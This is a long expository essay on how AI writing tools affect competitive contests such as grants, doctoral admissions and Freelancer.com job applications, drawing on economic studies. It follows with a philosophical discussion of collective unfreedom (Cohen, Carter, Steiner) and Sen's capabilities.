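*Success functions in large contests* (2024) studies contests in which each player's result is effort plus luck, and the cost of effort rises with its square. In that model, a tool that halves the cost of any given effort doubles what everyone spends, because players double their effort, which would have quadrupled their costs without the tool. Their chances stay the same, so even a free tool makes all of them worse off. If effort is capped, for example by a strict page limit, the tool could instead reduce spending by letting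 people reach the limit at lower cost. The finding that spending stays the same is therefore a useful middle case, not a general law.

### Tournaments that pay for output

Sally and Bob's revisions were useless to anyone else. Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981) studies contests in which effort produces something useful. In their model, two workers invest in skill, and luck affects how much each produces. The firm pays a larger prize to the worker who produces more, regardless of the margin.

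Suppose each unit of output sells for 10, and training to produce a given number of units costs half the square of that number. The tenth unit then adds about 10 to a worker's costs, so the worker earns the most by training to produce ten units. Those units sell for 100 and cost 50 in training, which leaves the worker 50.

The firm can get workers to train this much by choosing the right gap between the two prizes. If the gap is too wide, they train too much, and another firm can attract them with a narrower one. Firms also compete for workers, so they pay out the full value of output in prizes. Lazear and Rosen conclude that when workers are equally able and don't mind risk, the tournament is as efficient as paying them for each unit they produce.

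In this example, a tool that halves the cost of training has a different effect from an assistant in the grant contest. Each worker now produces 20 units worth 200 at a cost of 100, leaving 100 instead of 50. Both prizes rise by 100, so the gap between them stays the same.

The difference is partly that the firm sets the prize. It has a reason to match the rewards to the value of the work, and it has more to pay out when workers produce more. Nobody adjusts the number of seafront plots in this way. The efficient result is also less certain when workers differ in ability and firms can't tell them apart, because less able workers then try to join firms designed for abler ones.

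Corchón's model allows for contests between these cases, in which effort increases the prize, but by less than it costs. Suppose each revision by Sally or Bob improves the project and adds 0.25 to the value of the grant for whoever wins. When a revision costs 1, they make 33.3 each and the grant is worth about 117. When assistants halve the cost, they make 100 each and the grant is worth 150. Yet each still expects a net gain of only 25, because the pair's total spending on revisions rises by as much as the value of the grant. The assistants may still do good if the better project also benefits other people, such as patients.

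### Contests that choose the right person

Even useless effort can help a funder find the better applicant. Suppose each revision takes Sally half as much effort as it takes Bob because she is abler, not because she has an assistant. The contest then raises her chance of winning from one-half, as in a coin toss, to two-thirds, but it uses up effort worth 44.4. If the grant is worth the same to both of them, the contest is better than a coin toss only if her project is worth at least 267 more to the public than his.

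Some contests rank less productive people above more productive ones. Corchón describes a model of a large firm whose divisions lobby head office for money. The most productive managers lobby less because they have better uses for their time, so they receive less money than unproductive managers.

Whether AI assistants make the contest worse at picking the abler applicant depends on whom they help. If they halve the effort both applicants need to write a proposal of a given quality, Sally, who is abler, still wins two times out of three. If they halve only Bob's, because Sally already writes well without help, the two become equally likely to win.

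In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) examine a contest in which people can make two kinds of effort. Creative effort, such as deciding how to approach a problem, achieves more when abler people make it. Mechanistic effort, such as writing standard code, achieves the same whoever makes it, and AI makes it more productive. Like a degree that works as a costly signal, good results show who is able only if abler people need less effort to achieve them. Once AI is capable enough, everyone relies on mechanistic effort, so abler people lose that advantage and the results no longer identify them. Competition also drives less able people to make more mechanistic effort than they would alone.

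To test the model, Qiu and colleagues used a language model to count creative and mechanistic techniques in nearly 1,500 scripts from machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. More able contestants scored about 4 per cent higher. They used about 50 per cent more creative techniques according to one passage of the paper, and about twice as many according to another, but nearly the same number of mechanistic ones. Because the competitions took place before ChatGPT, they show only that contests could sort people when AI was weak. Evidence that the sorting fails when AI is strong has to come from elsewhere, such as hiring.

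Qiu and colleagues recommend tests that require more creative work and larger rewards for the top performers. Hirsch, by contrast, proposed lowering the pay for top jobs. Each proposal makes sense given its aim, since Hirsch wanted people to compete less and Qiu and colleagues want them to compete through more creative work. But Qiu and colleagues' advice depends on AI being much less helpful with creative work than with other work. Their evidence for this comes partly from 2023 research on GPT-4. If newer systems can also decide how to approach a problem, harder tests may not separate candidates for long.

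The judges of a contest can use AI too. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), a paper on scientific peer review, notes that AI makes it easier both for authors to polish papers and for reviewers to avoid reading them carefully. An editor then has to consider both the effort authors waste and how well the reviews pick out good work.

### Places on doctoral programmes

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) applies these ideas to young economists who want a doctorate. Many first spend a year or two as "pre-docs", working for a professor at low pay in the hope of a strong recommendation letter. Top doctoral programmes have a fixed number of places in the short run, so each good letter is worth less when more applicants have one.

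In Wang's model, AI makes all the pre-docs and their professors more productive. Professors write more good letters, and the chance of admission with such a letter falls. Each professor gains by using AI to improve a pre-doc's prospects, but the professors would all do better if they could agree not to escalate. Pre-docs may be no better off. Wang also describes "effort laundering", in which someone uses AI to produce polished routine work without much thought or ability. Professors who want to keep their letters credible must then judge pre-docs by their original ideas.

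Assuming that the number of places is fixed is reasonable for a few years, and this assumption accounts for much of the result. Wang cites a similar squeeze in publishing long before generative AI. Between the 1970s and the early 2010s, submissions to the five leading economics journals nearly doubled while the number of articles they published fell. The share they accepted dropped from about 15 per cent to 6 per cent, and the average paper became nearly three times as long.

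The claim that good letters multiply is less well supported. If professors write them only for able pre-docs, the number of good letters depends on how many able pre-docs they hire, and Wang's analysis shows that AI may reduce hiring by automating routine work. Many more good letters would therefore require either more hiring or lower standards. Wang also expects pre-doctoral work to become longer and more demanding, but pre-docs in the model can choose only between high and low effort, so it can't show their hours continuing to rise.

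In the model, professors value the additional papers the work produces, and other researchers may benefit from them. Wang's formal result is only that competition uses up at least part of the gain from AI, but the summary table shows the total welfare of professors and pre-docs falling. Their total welfare would fall only if the losses from competition exceeded the value of the additional papers, which the formal result doesn't establish.

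Wang proposes tests of the model but doesn't carry them out. One prediction is that the share of pre-docs who enter top-ten programmes won't rise after they adopt AI, while the number of papers expected of a successful applicant will. A flat share would be weak evidence of an arms race, since a fixed number of places would keep it from rising much even if nobody worked harder. An increase in the papers expected would be better evidence, especially if the additional papers added little to what economists know.

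## What AI writing tools did to competition among job applicants

Nobody has tested Wang's predictions about pre-docs, but economists have studied a similar contest on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short remote jobs. An employer posts a task, such as repairing a website, and freelancers reply with a short letter and a bid, the price they ask. In April 2023 the company introduced a tool that writes the letter. The company recorded who had access to the tool, who used it and who got the work.

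Two teams have analysed these records. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) covers eight months around the tool's launch. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) compares longer periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then simulates a market in which employers learn nothing from letters.

### A letter at one click

The tool, called the AI Bid Writer, turns a job description into a letter tailored to it, which the freelancer can edit or send as is. Only people with a Plus membership ($8.95 a month) or higher could use it. Employers couldn't see who had access or which letters came from the tool.

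Cui and colleagues examined 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a programming language for websites. The average job drew 51 applications. Freelancers with access to the tool sent 85 per cent of all applications, because the busiest freelancers already had the membership it required. About 65 per cent of those with access tried the tool, and it produced roughly 17 per cent of the letters sent after the launch. Freelancers sent more than three-quarters of these letters within a minute of clicking the button.

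Cui and colleagues measured how well a letter was tailored to a job by how much its important words overlapped with those in the job description. The measure is crude, but it predicted success before the launch. An applicant whose letter was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) more tailored than another's was about 17 per cent more likely to get the job.

The researchers estimated the tool's effect using difference-in-differences. They subtracted the change among freelancers without access from the change among freelancers with it, so that anything affecting both groups equally, such as a quiet month, would cancel out. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about five weeks earlier, which complicated the comparison because the two groups might have adopted it at different speeds. Cui and colleagues assumed that GPT-4's effect had settled within a month.

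The researchers found that access to the tool raised tailoring by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, including people who had access but ignored it. Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.31 standard deviations.

Access also raised the chance of a callback, which on this site means a private chat with the employer, by 5.2 per cent, or about four more callbacks per thousand applications. Cui and colleagues consider this result suggestive but not robust, because it could disappear if the two groups' callback rates would have followed slightly different trends even without access. That is a real possibility, since freelancers with access had been sending 19 applications per active week, while the others had been sending only two.

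The 5.2 per cent figure measures the advantage of having the tool when most rivals have it too, so even if it is exactly right, it doesn't show that applicants as a whole gained. In the grant contest, Sally and Bob each had a reason to buy an assistant, but neither was better off once both had one. A study comparing applicants with and without assistants would still have found that assistants help.

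### Good letters become less useful

Before the launch, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring was associated with a rise of about half a percentage point in the chance of a callback. Afterwards, the rise was about a quarter of a point, a fall of 51.8 per cent by Cui and colleagues' estimate. They also found that tailoring was no longer linked to job offers. The link with callbacks weakened within a month and stayed weaker until the data ended. It weakened more among employers who had hired on the site before, perhaps because they could compare the new letters with the old ones.

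The tool helped weak letter-writers most. Freelancers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation better than average improved only about half as much as the average freelancer. Once careless applicants can send tailored letters too, employers have less reason to treat a tailored letter as a sign of care or ability. In the same way, degrees in Spence's model would stop signaling ability if less able people could earn them easily.

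Freelancers who didn't use the tool were also affected. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70 per cent for letters written with it and by 36 per cent for other letters. Some of those other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, but presumably many freelancers went on writing their own as carefully as before. They suffered a positional externality, because their care did less to win callbacks once employers couldn't tell their letters from generated ones.

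Employers turned to evidence that was harder to fake. A freelancer's reputation score, which depends on past jobs and reviews, became 22 per cent more strongly linked to callbacks, though its link to final offers barely changed. Cui and colleagues found no clear change in bids, pay or the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work. The tool seems to have affected which freelancers employers noticed much more than how many they hired.

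### What a good letter used to be worth

Galdin and Silbert measured the value of a letter in dollars. They collected about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250 that employers posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to grade a large sample of the letters on nine questions. Five, which counted double, were about how closely the freelancer engaged with the job, such as whether the letter showed an understanding of the task. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English. A letter that the freelancer copied almost word for word from another application got no credit on the five specific questions.

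Before ChatGPT, a cover letter that was one standard deviation better improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $150. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement in the letter helped only as much as lowering the bid by $15.

Employers had good reason to care about letters, because a good letter was a sign of effort and effort predicted good work. Freelancers who spent longer on an application generally wrote better letters and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, time spent still predicted the rating, but the quality of the letter no longer did.

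Among letters written with the tool, those that took more time tended to get lower grades. Yet Cui and colleagues found that when the same freelancer spent longer revising the tool's drafts, the application was more likely to succeed. An extra 3.2 minutes of revision was associated with a rise of 0.29 percentage points in the chance of an offer, which averaged 0.44 per cent. The revision may not have caused the success, since people may spend more time on jobs that suit them. But employers may also have noticed something in the revised letters that the grades missed.

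### A simulated market without letters

The comparison of the two periods doesn't show whether employers ended up hiring less able people, because nobody can observe ability directly and the jobs and freelancers on the site also changed over those years. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model in which freelancers choose a bid and how much effort to put into a letter. As in Spence's model, abler people find this effort easier. Employers weigh the bid, the letter and visible facts such as the freelancer's reputation and country. Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the letters and kept everything else the same.

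In the simulation, employers hire freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. This is partly because abler freelancers tend to need higher pay to take a job, so when they can't prove their ability, they can't easily win by bidding less either. If they had been willing to work for less than others, employers would still have hired many of them for their low bids. Among the fifth of freelancers who need the most pay, employers hire the most able 24 per cent less often and the least able 39 per cent more often.

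Winning bids fall by 5 per cent in the simulation. Galdin and Silbert also estimate each side's surplus, or net gain from the hires. Freelancers' surplus falls by 4 per cent, even though they no longer put any effort into letters. Employers' surplus rises by less than 1 per cent, since the savings on pay roughly make up for the weaker hires. Total surplus falls by 1 per cent.

These results depend on inferring ability from the effort freelancers put into their applications, so a capable person who wrote in a hurry counts as less able. The link between effort and five-star ratings gives this method some support, but only for freelancers whom employers hired. The simulation also assumes that letters no longer provide any signal and that employers have no new way to test applicants, whereas a good letter still had some value in 2024. The figures of 19 and 14 per cent are therefore estimates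 of the effect of losing the signal entirely, and the actual effect of ChatGPT may have been smaller.

### Comparing the two studies

The table separates observed results from simulated ones. The 2023 observations come from Cui and colleagues, and the other two columns come from Galdin and Silbert.

| | Observed after the tool's launch in 2023 | Observed before and after ChatGPT | Simulated without letters |
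|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letters | Link with callbacks fell by 52% | Worth $26 before, $15 after | Worth nothing, by assumption |
| Reputation | Link with callbacks rose by 22% | Worth $28 before, $46 after | Employers' preferences unchanged, by assumption |
| Share of jobs filled | No clear change | Fell by 3% | Falls by 1.5% |
| Average winning bid | No clear change | $113 before, $108 after | Falls by 5% |
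| Ability of those hired | Not measured | Not measured | Top fifth hired 19% less, bottom fifth 14% more |

The studies agree that good letters lost much of their value and that employers gave more weight to reputation. They measured letter quality differently and covered different kinds of jobs, which makes the agreement more convincing.

The two studies differ on how well reputation can replace cover letters. Cui and colleagues take the steady hiring rate as a sign that work histories partly made up for the information lost from letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible facts explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in the ability that letters used to reveal. Both could be right, because employers can fill as many jobs as before with less suitable people. The share of jobs that freelancers completed hardly changed in either study. This is evidence against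 a collapse in quality, but a freelancer can complete a job without doing it well.

The evidence on pay is less clear. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average winning bid fell by nearly 5 per cent, almost exactly as in the simulation. But the median stayed at $100, and the mix of jobs may have changed. Cui and colleagues found no fall in the months after the launch.

### Writing help that didn't disappoint employers

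An earlier experiment found no sign that writing help misleads employers. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports the experiment, which involved 480,948 people joining an online labour market in the summer of 2021. A randomly chosen half got software that pointed out spelling and grammar errors and suggested clearer wording as they wrote their profiles. They were 8 per cent more likely than the others to find work.

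Employers gave the workers in both groups an average private rating of about 8.84 out of ten. If good writing had been a sign of ability, the software should have led some employers to hire people who then disappointed them. Van Inwegen and colleagues calculate that they would probably have detected even a fairly small drop in quality among the extra hires. They conclude that clear writing mainly helps employers see what an applicant can do.

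The results may differ from those on Freelancer.com because the tools changed different things. The spelling software corrected what people had written about themselves, while the AI Bid Writer tailored applications to particular jobs, which employers had been treating as a sign of effort. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay more for applicants who tailored their applications, but not clearly for general qualities such as good English.

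The experiment also doesn't show that the software increased total hiring. Suppose two equally large groups of applicants would each have got 50 jobs, but the software moved two jobs from the group without help to the group with it. The groups would then have 48 and 52 jobs, and a researcher would report that help raised the chance of getting a job by 8 per cent, even though no jobs had been added. Van Inwegen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure such losses to rivals. They expect the losses to be small, and perhaps even welcome if they fall on established workers, since newcomers struggle to get a first job.

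*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) explains why help with writing can make applicants harder or easier to judge. Suppose an expert's letter deserves eight points and a novice's five. A tool that adds one point to the expert's letter and three to the novice's narrows the gap from three points to one, so an employer who reads a little carelessly will confuse them more often. If the tool instead adds three points to the expert's letter and one to the novice's, the gap grows to five.

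In a 2023 experiment, 343 people wrote job applications or pitches for new businesses. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with the option of revising the text with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing tried to tell whether the writers knew the field. When writers could use ChatGPT, the evaluators' errors grew by 4 to 9 per cent, and their demand for costlier evidence, such as a background check, rose by about 6 to 9 per cent.

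ChatGPT had the opposite effect for writers from countries where English isn't a main language. It helped the experts among them more than the novices, so evaluators judged this group more accurately. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people with weaker English can guide the software better in a familiar field because they know its terms. Across all the writers, novices gained only slightly more than experts, and the difference could be due to chance. The ChatGPT version was also the second draft, so some of the effect may come from revising rather than from ChatGPT.

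### More applications for the same jobs

AI tools also make it easier to apply for more jobs, because cover letters take less work to write. Cui and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from June 2025 that applications on LinkedIn had risen by 45 per cent in a year, and many people attributed much of the rise to AI. The coding jobs in Galdin and Silbert's study drew an average of 29 applications each before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

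Galdin and Silbert counted about 92,000 applicants on Freelancer.com in the 23 months before ChatGPT's release and 134,000 in the 20 months after it. AI may not have caused the whole increase, since people join such a site for many reasons. Cui and colleagues saw no large jump in applications when the tool arrived. They suggest that the site's monthly limits may have prevented one. These were 6 applications for free members, 50 for Basic members and 100 for Plus members.

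Whatever the cause, each application became much less likely to succeed. Its chance of winning fell by 55 per cent, almost entirely because each job drew more applications. Galdin and Silbert estimate from clicks and other records that employers considered about 12 applications per job in the earlier period and 17 in the later one, while the number they didn't consider rose from about 17 to 46.

Employers could also give tests that applicants can't pass with AI, or offer short trial contracts and judge the work itself, as Galdin and Silbert recommend. Either would give able freelancers another way to prove themselves, but would probably take applicants longer than the minute or two they used to spend on a letter.

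### Who gained and who lost

In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average time freelancers took between opening a job post and applying fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08. Multiplying these averages by the number of applications gives a rough total of the time all applicants spent, though the averages come from slightly different periods.

| | Applications per job | Minutes per application | Total minutes per job |
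|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 28.9 | 1.47 | 42 |
| After ChatGPT | 62.7 | 1.08 | 68 |

Applicants together spent about 25 minutes more on each job, although each application took less time. Whether AI wasted or saved time overall depends on why there were more applications. If AI caused the whole increase, it added those 25 minutes. If the extra people would have applied anyway, the total at the old pace would have been 92 minutes, so AI saved about 24. The net effect is probably somewhere in between, and could be close to zero.

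Competition for each job was close to zero-sum, because the tool didn't noticeably change how many jobs employers filled. Freelancers who had access to the tool and used to send generic letters probably gained, at least at first. So did those with long records of good reviews. People who had stood out by writing careful letters lost some of that advantage. Newcomers probably lost as well, because they had no reviews to rely on instead. However, the spelling experiment shows that a simpler kind of help can improve a newcomer's chances.

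In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, total surplus falls by 1 per cent even after counting the writing effort saved, so the simulated market is slightly negative-sum, though particular freelancers gain or lose much more. A fall that small could easily become a gain under other assumptions. The simulation also leaves out any help AI gives freelancers with the coding itself, which could benefit both employers and freelancers.

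The damage could be greater elsewhere. When letters became less informative, employers on Freelancer.com could still consult reviews from earlier jobs. Cui and colleagues point out that first-time job seekers and college applicants often have no comparable record, so the people judging them have less other evidence to use.

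## Options open to each person but not to all at once

When 63 freelancers apply for the same coding job, each may be able to get it, but at most one will. A combined list of the freelancers' options would include the same job 63 times. The philosopher G. A. Cohen invented a starker case to argue that a group can lack a freedom that each of its members has.

### The locked room

Ten people are in a room with one locked door and one heavy key on the floor. Anyone who carries the key to the door can open it and leave. But the jailer has installed a device that shuts the door after one person goes through, and nobody inside can open it again. As it happens, nobody tries to leave.

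Cohen held that each of the ten is free to leave, since nothing would stop any of them from picking up the key. Yet each has this freedom only if the others don't use theirs. The ten are not free to leave together, and Cohen called this "collective unfreedom".

Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, compares the locked room with a prison that everyone can leave, one after another. In both places, each person can either stay or leave, but hardly anyone would say that the two groups are equally free.

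The two cases differ in which choices the ten people can carry out together. Each person can leave or stay, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of choices. A combination is jointly feasible if everyone in it can do their part. In the prison that everyone can leave, all 1,024 are jointly feasible. In the locked room, only 11 are: the one in which everybody stays and the ten in which only one person leaves.

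The table shows what happens if the jailer resets the device to let more people out.

| People the door lets out | Options each person has | Jointly feasible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 56 |
| 5 | 2 | 638 |
| 9 | 2 | 1,023 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |

The middle column never changes, although the group's situation improves a great deal. Let S₁ to S₁₀ be the ten people's option sets and F the set of jointly feasible combinations. An option belongs to a person's set if that person has it in at least one combination in F. We can therefore work out every S from F, but not F from the S's, because many different F's give the same ten sets.

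### Cohen's argument about workers

Cohen wanted to answer people who say that capitalism leaves workers free because any of them can rise out of the working class. He accepted much of what they say. His argument, which he set out most fully in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), runs roughly as follows:

1. A worker is forced to work for an employer only if he has no acceptable alternative.
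2. Running a shop or another small business is an acceptable alternative, and some workers manage to start one.
3. At any given time, there are more openings of this kind than workers trying to take them.
4. So each worker, considered alone, is free to leave the working class.
5. But there are far fewer openings than workers, because capitalism needs a large hired workforce.
6. So each worker is free to leave only while most of the others stay, and workers as a class are not free to leave.

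Suppose a town has 1,000 workers and 50 openings for those who want to leave, and 20 workers are trying to. Even if all 20 succeed, 30 openings remain, so any one of the other 980 could also leave. But no more than 50 workers can leave in total.

The philosopher George Brenkert challenged the fourth step, from unused openings to individual freedom, and Cohen (1985) defended it in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* The step holds in the locked room if everyone is strong enough to lift the key. It is less certain in the town, because a shop for sale is not an opening for someone who can't borrow the money to buy it. Cohen had pointed to immigrants who arrived in Britain with almost nothing and built up small businesses. Their success shows that poverty doesn't close every opening, but it is little evidence about workers who are also ill or have relatives to look after. Even if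 the fourth step fails, that doesn't help the defenders of capitalism whom Cohen was answering, because some workers then lack even the individual freedom he had granted them, and there are still too few openings for the class.

Gray (1988), in *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom*, separates three claims that Cohen's case combines: that private property makes workers unfree, that workers are collectively unfree, and that they are forced to sell their labour. His best-known objection to the claim about collective unfreedom is that a telephone system can't carry calls from all its subscribers at once, but we don't usually think this makes telephone users an unfree class.

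Cohen had discussed a similar case, in which a hotel with 100 guests offers a trip in a coach with 40 seats and only 30 guests want to go. He was willing to call the guests collectively unfree to take the trip, but he didn't think every collective unfreedom was regrettable. The share of the group that could act matters, and it is 40 per cent for the coach, 10 per cent for the room and 5 per cent in the invented town. What happens to everyone else also matters, since a guest who misses the coach spends the day at the hotel, whereas a worker who can't find an opening must spend his working life under somebody else's control.

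This is a good answer to Gray, but it somewhat weakens Cohen's complaint. If harmless shortages also make people collectively unfree, showing that workers are collectively unfree doesn't yet show that anything is wrong. The complaint depends on how bad it is to work for an employer, which people disagreed about before Cohen wrote.

### Restating the problem one person at a time

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter argues that a group's freedom is the sum of its members' freedom. He thinks we can restate whatever is true in talk of collective unfreedom as a loss to individuals. In the locked room, for example, each person is unfree to leave once somebody else has left.

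Two features of Carter's measure help here. First, it counts sets of actions a person can carry out together. A gunman who says "your money or your life" leaves his victim able to keep either but not both, and Carter's measure records the loss. Second, it gives more weight to options a person is more likely to have. Suppose each of the other nine people in the room has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaving within the next hour. Someone who waits an hour before deciding then has only about a 63 per cent chance of still being able to leave, compared with 100 per cent in the prison that everyone can leave. The difference is a loss to each individual, so there is no need to mention the group.

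Carter applies the same method to workers. A worker who wants to move up must usually work harder and live more frugally than a rich person who wants to stay rich, and is less likely to succeed. The worker has fewer combinations of actions open to him and a lower chance of being able to carry them out, so he has less freedom as an individual even if he could eventually leave his class.

Carter's approach has trouble with one version of the locked room. If it is certain that nobody else will leave, each person's chance of being able to leave is 100 per cent, just as in the other prison. Schmidt notes that there is then no difference between the two prisons under Carter's method. The problem raises a serious question about whether people are free when they depend entirely on others happening to leave them alone, though it may seem artificial because nobody could be that certain in real life.

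Another philosopher, Matthew Kramer, tries to explain the difference by the quality of the options, since leaving without trapping nine people is better than leaving and trapping them. Schmidt replies with a case in which nine of the ten prisoners are guilty and would serve their just sentences if the door closed. The tenth is innocent, would be locked up for life, and must wait two hours before she may leave. She would do nothing wrong by leaving, so Kramer's explanation no longer applies, but for those two hours her future still depends on what the other nine decide.

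Schmidt's own explanation comes from the republican theory of freedom, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this theory, one person dominates another if he has a power to interfere in her choices that she doesn't control, even if he never uses it. Everyone in the locked room has the power to imprison the other nine for good. Someone who fears being trapped can avoid it only by leaving first, which traps the others. In Gray's telephone system, by contrast, a single subscriber has almost no power to stop anyone else from calling. Many subscribers would have to act together to do that, and they have no reason to.

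This explanation distinguishes the room from the telephone system, as most people would. A simpler rule, that a person is free to do something only if everyone could do it at once, would count people as unfree in both cases. Schmidt also keeps Carter's view that a group's freedom is the sum of its members' freedom, partly because people belong to so many groups. If collective unfreedom counted separately, we would have to decide which groups matter, and the candidates could include everyone with the same surname.

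Domination explains why the locked room is much worse than the coach trip, but we still need the list of jointly feasible combinations. When Sally buys the last plot on the seafront, Bob loses the option of buying it, although she never had any power over the rest of his life. Schmidt doesn't apply his account of the room directly to workers, because workers don't usually dominate each other. He points instead to employers and to people who decide who gets in, such as university admissions officers who can favour applicants from the right families. They have power over a worker who tries to move up, whether or not there are enough places.

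### Is the total amount of freedom fixed?

In the locked room, once one person leaves, no one else can. The philosopher Hillel Steiner held that all freedom is like this. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), he proposed a "Law of Conservation of Liberty", under which people can gain or lose liberty relative to each other but their total never changes.

Steiner says that a person is unfree to do something if and only if another person's action makes it impossible. He applies this to particular acts, each with its own time and place. Two tennis players can both be free to compete at Wimbledon, but they can't both be free to win the same championship, because if both try, one will prevent the other. Every particular act also needs particular physical things. If Bob controls the things an act requires, Sally doesn't, so only Bob is free to do it. The argument applies even to singing, since each singer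 needs a place to stand.

A beer example in *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996) helps show how the total stays fixed. When someone puts a bottle in his own refrigerator, he becomes free to fetch it and his neighbour becomes unfree to do so. Suppose Bob and Sally have five bottles each and neither lets the other touch them, so each is free to drink half of the ten. If each brews five more, each is still free to drink only half of the beer. If Bob then gives Sally six of his ten bottles, his share falls to 20 per cent and hers rises to 80 per cent, but the two shares still add up to 100 per cent.

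If Steiner were right, nobody could justify restricting some people's liberty by saying that the restriction increases total liberty, and the only question left would be how to divide that total. It would also be impossible for everyone's freedom to grow, even if the goods in question were not positional.

But the result depends heavily on how Steiner counts. With twice as many bottles, Bob and Sally can each drink twice as much as before, and most people would say that both have gained options. Their liberty stays the same only because Steiner sets every bottle that Bob gains against one he may not touch. A person's share of all possible acts is a comparative measure, like a place in a ranking, so it can't rise for everyone at once.

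*Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* also disputes the claim that only one person can be free to do a given act. Each of the two tennis players can be free to concede the match, even though they can't both concede it, because neither intends to and so neither prevents the other. A passenger can be free to take a certain seat on a bus simply because nobody else will take it. Steiner's definition rules this out by requiring that people's freedoms never conflict, whatever they try to do.

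Carter identifies the related mistake of confusing the number of actions that can happen with the number of freedoms people can have. Only one person will ever leave the locked room, but before anyone does, ten people have the option.

Suppose a garden bench has one seat, and Bob wants to sit on it on three days out of ten and Sally on two other days. If Bob owns the bench and keeps Sally off it, he could sit there on all ten days and she on none, which makes ten options in total. If the bench is open to whoever comes first, Bob could use it on every day except Sally's two, and Sally on every day except his three. That makes eight options for him and seven for her, or 15 in total, even though the bench still holds only one person at a time. Carter therefore agrees with Cohen that the total can depend on how a society arranges property.

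Steiner could reply that some of the 15 options are insecure. If Sally changed her plans and came on one of Bob's days, one of them would have to stand. That is true, but an insecure option on seven days is still better than never being allowed to sit down. The reply is stronger if both want the bench every day. Then they have only ten days of use between them under any rule, and each day one gains is a day the other loses. So rivalry limits how many people can act at once, but it makes their options zero-sum only when enough of them want to act at the same time.

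### Falling behind in income

One person can lose options because another gets richer, even when the two never want the same thing. Sen's concept of capability, meaning what a person is actually able to do or be, explains how. Sen (1983) argues in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* that poverty can be relative in income and absolute in capability at the same time.

His main example was Adam Smith's labourer and his linen shirt. The labourer wants to avoid shame altogether, not just to be less ashamed than his neighbours, and he either can or can't. Only what he must own to do so varies from one society to another.

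Suppose a family earns 18,000 a year and spends 10,000 on food and rent. The remaining 8,000 is just enough for the clothes, phones and outings that people in its town expect. Then most households get richer and expect more, so keeping up costs 12,000. The family's income rises to 20,000, and prices stay the same. It can still buy everything it used to buy and have 2,000 left over, but it has entirely lost the capability to take part in the life of the town, because it is 2,000 short of what that now costs.

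A family that lacks what most others own can lose capabilities even if nobody looks down on it. Sen observed that where most families own cars, public transport may be poor, so a family without a car may find it harder to get around than it would in a poorer country. Where most people have refrigerators, shops may change how they sell food, making it harder to manage without one.

Sen held that poverty is more than inequality. If a famine cut everyone's income by the same proportion, many more people would go hungry, but a purely relative measure of poverty would show no increase because people's relative positions would stay the same.

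He also applied the argument to Hirsch's positional goods. To enjoy an uncrowded beach, I may need to know about it when other people don't. I don't care about being better informed than they are, only about having a quiet swim, but I can't have the swim without the advantage.

The beach and the linen shirt both connect an absolute capability to a relative position, but only the capability the shirt provides can be extended to everyone at once. All the labourers in a town can wear linen and appear in public without shame on the same day. Giving the family the 2,000 it lacks lets it take part again without pushing anyone out. If somebody tells the whole town about the quiet beach, however, the beach won't be quiet. Richer households may respond to the labourers' linen by dressing better still, which would raise the cost of keeping up again. But they don't have to, so a town in which nobody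 is ashamed is possible.

How much a person needs also depends on which people count as the community. Mark Peacock points out that Sen's approach allows for an "affluent poor". For example, a family with a good income might not be able to join in the life of a much richer neighbourhood. Its exclusion is real, but it is doubtful whether we should call the family poor if it has other options, such as moving to a neighbourhood where it would fit in.

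### When a capability depends on other people's choices

In Sen's examples, what other people own affects what a family can do. The economist Kaushik Basu drew a more general conclusion in his 1987 review of Sen's book *Commodities and Capabilities*. If what I can achieve depends on what you choose, there may be no complete list of my capabilities until we know your choice, and your capabilities may depend on my choice in the same way.

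Suppose 50 of a village's 100 households use a bus service that needs at least 40 to keep running. If ten of them buy cars and stop taking the bus, the service survives. If an eleventh does the same, the company cancels it, and the remaining 39 households can no longer get to town. Each of the 11 buyers has gained an option, and none of them meant to take one away. But whether a household without a car can reach town depends on how many others use the bus.

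Unlike a prisoner in the locked room, who can leave only if the others don't, a villager can take the bus only if enough others also use it. If the bus has enough seats, all 100 households could use it, although none could keep it running alone. An option can therefore depend on other people without being rivalrous, and sometimes people gain options because others use theirs.

A telephone system can have both effects. Ten subscribers form 45 pairs who could call each other, while 100 form 4,950. If the exchange can carry only 20 calls at once, new and old subscribers will sometimes find it busy, but they can all reach many more people than before. This is a further reason to think Gray was right about telephones, unless calls fail so often that people would prefer the smaller network.

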